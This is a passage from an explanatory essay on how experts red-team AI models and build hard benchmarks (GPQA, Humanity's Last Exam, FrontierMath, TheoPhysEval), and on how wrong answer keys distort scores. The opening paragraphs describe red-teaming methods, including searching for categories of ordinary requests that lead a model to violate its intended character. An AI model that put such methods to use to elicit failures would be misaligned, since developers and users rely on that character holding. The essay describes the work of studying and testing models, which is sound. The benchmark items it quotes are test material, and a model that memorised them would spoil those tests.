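People also notice harms that a classifier wasn't built to recognise. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on image generators, argues that automated methods lack the cultural and linguistic knowledge to detect subtle failures. An innocent-looking request can produce an image that demeans a particular community, and a tester from that community may be the only one who notices. The paper's system, Seed2Harvest, starts from prompts that people wrote and automatically generates many more from them.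 It still relies on people for ideas, which Anthropic's crowdworkers ran short of.

Rahn, Qi and colleagues point out in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026) that fixed tests miss rare failures, while searches that optimise a prompt tend to produce text no real user would write. They instead search for categories of ordinary request, described in plain language, that lead a model to violate the character its developer intended.

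A category of requests is more useful than a single prompt because a company can count how often users make requests of that kind. If a model fails on 30% of requests in a category, and one in 5,000 real requests belongs to it, users will see the failure about six times in every 100,000 requests. A tester trying requests at random would need about 50,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing the failure once, but a tester who knows the category would need nine.

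## Questions written by experts to defeat models

Only a specialist can spot some of the errors that language models make, such as a mistake in a quantum theory calculation. To find such errors, specialists write hard questions with short answers, such as a number or a choice from a list. They work out each answer once, and software can then mark any number of models against the answer key. This costs far less than paying experts to review every proof or report, but if the key is wrong, the software marks a correct answer as wrong.

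### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of "Google-proof" questions at graduate level, in 2023. Going by the account in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they built it in four steps:

1. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions with four options.
2. Other specialists, who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one, answered the questions independently.
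3. Skilled people from outside the field tried them too. They could search the web freely and took more than 30 minutes on average.
4. From the full set of 448 questions, the researchers picked out a "Diamond" set of 198 that both specialists had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not.

On the full set, the specialists matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. The outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 39%.

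The gap between outsiders and specialists made GPQA useful for testing whether people can judge answers beyond their own expertise. In the debate experiments with stories, judges mainly lacked a text that the debaters could see. GPQA's outsiders could read everything on the open web and still didn't know the answer, so they lacked skill. If a critique or a debate lets them tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, it has probably supplied some of that skill. Outsiders scored 34% without help, and the specialists' 65 to 74% is a target.

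The target is uncertain because when a specialist disagrees with the answer key, either could be wrong. This is less of a problem in the Diamond set. Suppose 10% of the listed answers were originally wrong, and a specialist matched a correct listed answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. If specialists' mistakes were independent, two specialists would both match 49% of the correct answers but only 1% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the questions on which both matched would reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 0.2%.

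The test soon became too easy for models. Researchers can still use it to check whether outsiders notice a model's mistakes, but models now make few of them. A model that gets 95% of the Diamond questions right makes only ten mistakes, too few to measure a false positive rate precisely.

### Humanity's Last Exam

For their next test, organisers looked for questions that the best models of the day couldn't answer at all. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) with contributions from nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, sets out the process:

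1. A contributor submitted a question, its answer and a detailed explanation.
2. Several leading models tried it. The question went forward only if they failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and contributors revised their work. This left about 6,000 candidates.
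4. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to detect models that had been trained on the public ones.

The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Everyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the paper.

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that these scores were low partly by design, because they had filtered out questions that models could answer. They also warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, because a model that failed a question during filtering may get it right by luck on a second try. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with 55.5% on the 2,158 questions that need no image.

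### How the filter collects wrong keys

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the key is wrong, and the filter can't distinguish the two. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5%) have wrong keys. A good model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so it fails 190. It almost never matches a wrong key, so it also "fails" the other 50. Of the 240 questions that pass the filter, 50 have wrong keys, or 21%. In general, if w is the share of wrong keys and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions:

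share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The share rises quickly as models improve, even if the writers are as careful as before:

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Wrong keys among the questions it fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The organisers' figures allow a rough version of this calculation. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. The 5% is only a guess, and many attempts were probably new versions of a question that models had just answered. But retrying makes the problem worse, because a contributor who keeps altering a question until the models fail may stop at a version that is harder, or at one that is ambiguous or wrong, and either could win a prize.

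Reviewers therefore had many bad questions to catch, but the rules didn't require them to check the whole explanation if that would take more than five minutes. That is often too little time to find a mistake in a question that is supposed to need graduate training. The crowdworkers who wrote trick statements for *Adversarial NLI* faced a stricter check, because other people independently judged every apparent model failure.

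### What auditors found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used one of its agents and independent specialists to check all 321 questions that needed no image. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

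One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse's team objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, may not be chemically noble, and doesn't count as terrestrial matter in the relevant papers. Another question was how long a single-dose ampoule may be used after opening in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, but the team read the American pharmacy standard as setting that limit only for vials, which would mean an ampoule must be used immediately.

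FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse builds literature-search agents, so it has some interest in showing that they find errors, and a contradicting paper doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. But the two examples look like real errors.

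The organisers responded with their own review. In an updated version of their paper, Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions, and on 15.4% of questions across the whole exam. They argue that experts disagree this often on other difficult tests, and that much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure comes from how disagreements are counted. Their 18% becomes 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

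That point is fair, because if each of three reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of sound answers, at least one will object to 14% of them, while a majority will object to fewer than 1%. But a majority rule can miss an error that only the most specialised reviewer understands. Even on the organisers' count, the error rate is large compared with the gaps between leading models. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep revising.

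The largest audit, Alibaba's *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, models that tried each question eight times, and the team's own specialists, who made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many repairs affected only the explanation, which isn't used in marking, and some uncertain questions were in subjects such as the humanities where the team couldn't settle what was right, so not all 1,832 repaired or uncertain questions had wrong answer keys.

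Their test results give a better idea of the damage. In the table below, the "changed questions" are those whose wording or key the team altered:

| Model | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Whole test, before | Whole test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 43.3% |
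| Grok 4.1 | 8.3% | 43.1% | 19.9% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole test, which implies that about a quarter of the questions were changed. That share is similar to what the other audits found, although some of the changes only fixed garbled notation. The models stayed in the same order, so the errors distorted their scores much more than their ranking.

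Every model did better on the repaired questions than on the whole test. The filter would produce this pattern, since a fairly easy question could get into the exam only if something was wrong with it. But Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to spot suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so some of the new answer keys may favour the models' answers. Alibaba also tested two of its own Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its rivals.

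The repairs also made models look less overconfident. Models taking the exam state their confidence in each answer, and calibration error measures the mismatch between that confidence and correctness. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, because some of the confident answers originally marked wrong were right.

Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5%, so 44.5% of questions were marked wrong. If 15.4% of all answer keys are wrong and the model never matches them, they account for more than a third of its apparent failures.

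### FrontierMath and its corrections

Mathematics should be less prone to such disputes, since experts rarely disagree for long about what a calculation gives. Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, has four tiers of original problems. In July 2025 Epoch added the hardest, Tier 4, with 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. One of the problem writers recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the answer had to be a single exact number of at least 20 digits or so, however abstract the question. Nobody could guess such a number, and a computer can check it instantly. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch compares that answer with the key.

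The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 at launch. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch had changed the test in between:

| System | Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | 13% | Original |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 48% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
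| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. People then checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, Epoch corrected 12 and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public examples, so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones.

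These corrections affect how the earlier scores should be interpreted. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system of that name solved 23 of the 48 private problems, but only about 30 of the 48 were free of errors. If the system couldn't match the key on the flawed problems, it solved roughly three-quarters of the rest, about the same share as GPT-5.5 on the corrected version. Much of the jump from 48% to 75% could therefore come from better keys instead of better models. This estimate is an upper limit on the effect of the corrections, because some of the errors may not have prevented a match. The corrections affected 38% of the problems, far too few to explain the rise from 5% to 97.6%.

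The filter can't have caused all these errors. The features that make a question hard for a model also make its answer key hard to verify. A problem that takes a specialist several days to solve would also take a reviewer several days to check properly, and few people are able to check it.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI had already fixed two Tier 4 problems in January. The marking software was at fault in one case, so Epoch marked the old answers again. In the other, the question was wrong, so Epoch reran every model that had scored over 10%, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

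A separate concern is that OpenAI could see 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which might have given it an advantage. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an early comparison of models, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. That is slightly more than expected if access made no difference, so the result shows no sign of an advantage, though eight problems is a very small sample.

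### Fifty calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for the hardest problems they could devise in their own areas. Each problem needed an unpublished answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. The researchers did not filter out problems that models could solve, because they wanted a fair sample of the calculations physicists do.

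Contributors often adapted a result from one of their own papers. One took a calculation set in five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the answer in four dimensions. A physicist who had worked on the original calculation needed about a day to do this. Two of the weaker models found the paper and used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

Physicists usually give such answers as formulas, and the same formula can be written in many ways. To avoid relying on an LLM judge to compare them, the researchers supplied values for the quantities in each problem, including irrelevant ones, and asked for a number.

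With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems at a total cost of $116. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other three models solved between 21 and 34. Each model ran only once under each condition, so the scores are uncertain. A model with a true success rate of 91% would solve 49 or more about 5% of the time. Even so, Astra did much better than any single physicist could across such different fields.

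Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They checked these with the experts who had written the problems. In every case, the experts found a subtle error in their own solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If "several" means four, then four of Astra's five apparent failures (80%) were errors in the answer key, close to the 84% in the last row of the filtering table.

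The one remaining failure is also debatable. No model solved a problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, but the solution depends partly on wordplay in the question. For two other problems, an automated check after the final runs showed that the question hadn't specified a convention, like asking for an angle without saying whether to use degrees or radians. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept each convention the models had used.

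They don't conclude that Astra is a better physicist than the experts. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, found a question worth asking and turned it into something that can be computed. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current models are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when the first proves too hard. Tests with answer keys leave out those earlier stages by design.

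### When the model is right more often than the key

A mark of "wrong" means only that the model and the key disagree. While models were weak, the key was nearly always the one to trust. Suppose a key is right on 90% of questions, the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer:

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the key | Chance the model is right when they disagree |
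|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

A disagreement in the first row is good evidence that the model is wrong, while one in the third row is good evidence that the expert is. The score also compresses differences at the top, since a model that makes no mistakes scores less than two points higher than one that makes two in every hundred. A score above 90% would be suspicious, because the model would have to repeat some of the key's errors, perhaps after seeing the key in training.

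Someone still has to decide each dispute. The physicists went back to the person who wrote the question. That person knows it best but may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or may give in too easily to a model with a strong reputation. Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams propose repairs and a third group choose between them, which is slower but depends less on one person. An adjudicator could also read both solutions without knowing which was the official one. None of these methods requires the adjudicator to solve the problem from scratch.

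When answers are long, comparing several models' answers can help find errors in a question or its answer key. Models that make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same 20-digit number, so if several agree on one that differs from the key, the key or the question is probably wrong. On one of FrontierMath's public examples, several models' answer, 281718171540, differed from the key because the printed problem contained an error. Their answer was correct for the problem as printed. Agreement is weaker evidence of an error on multiple-choice questions, where models can easily pick the same wrong option.

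Researchers who recheck only the disagreements will bias the result in the model's favour. If the model has made the same mistake as the expert, nobody looks at the question again, so corrections can raise the model's score but hardly ever lower it. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct would show how large this bias is. For a test of 100 questions in the third row of the table, an evaluator might recheck the 12 or so disagreements and 20 of the answers marked correct, which is about a third of the work of checking everything.

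Some disputes over answers can't be settled by changing the answer key, because the question is ambiguous. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is the theoretical result. A model could defend either answer, depending on whether it took the question to be about the mathematics or about a real machine. Changing the key only changes which reading is penalized, whereas adding a few words to the question to specify the intended reading would remove the penalty.
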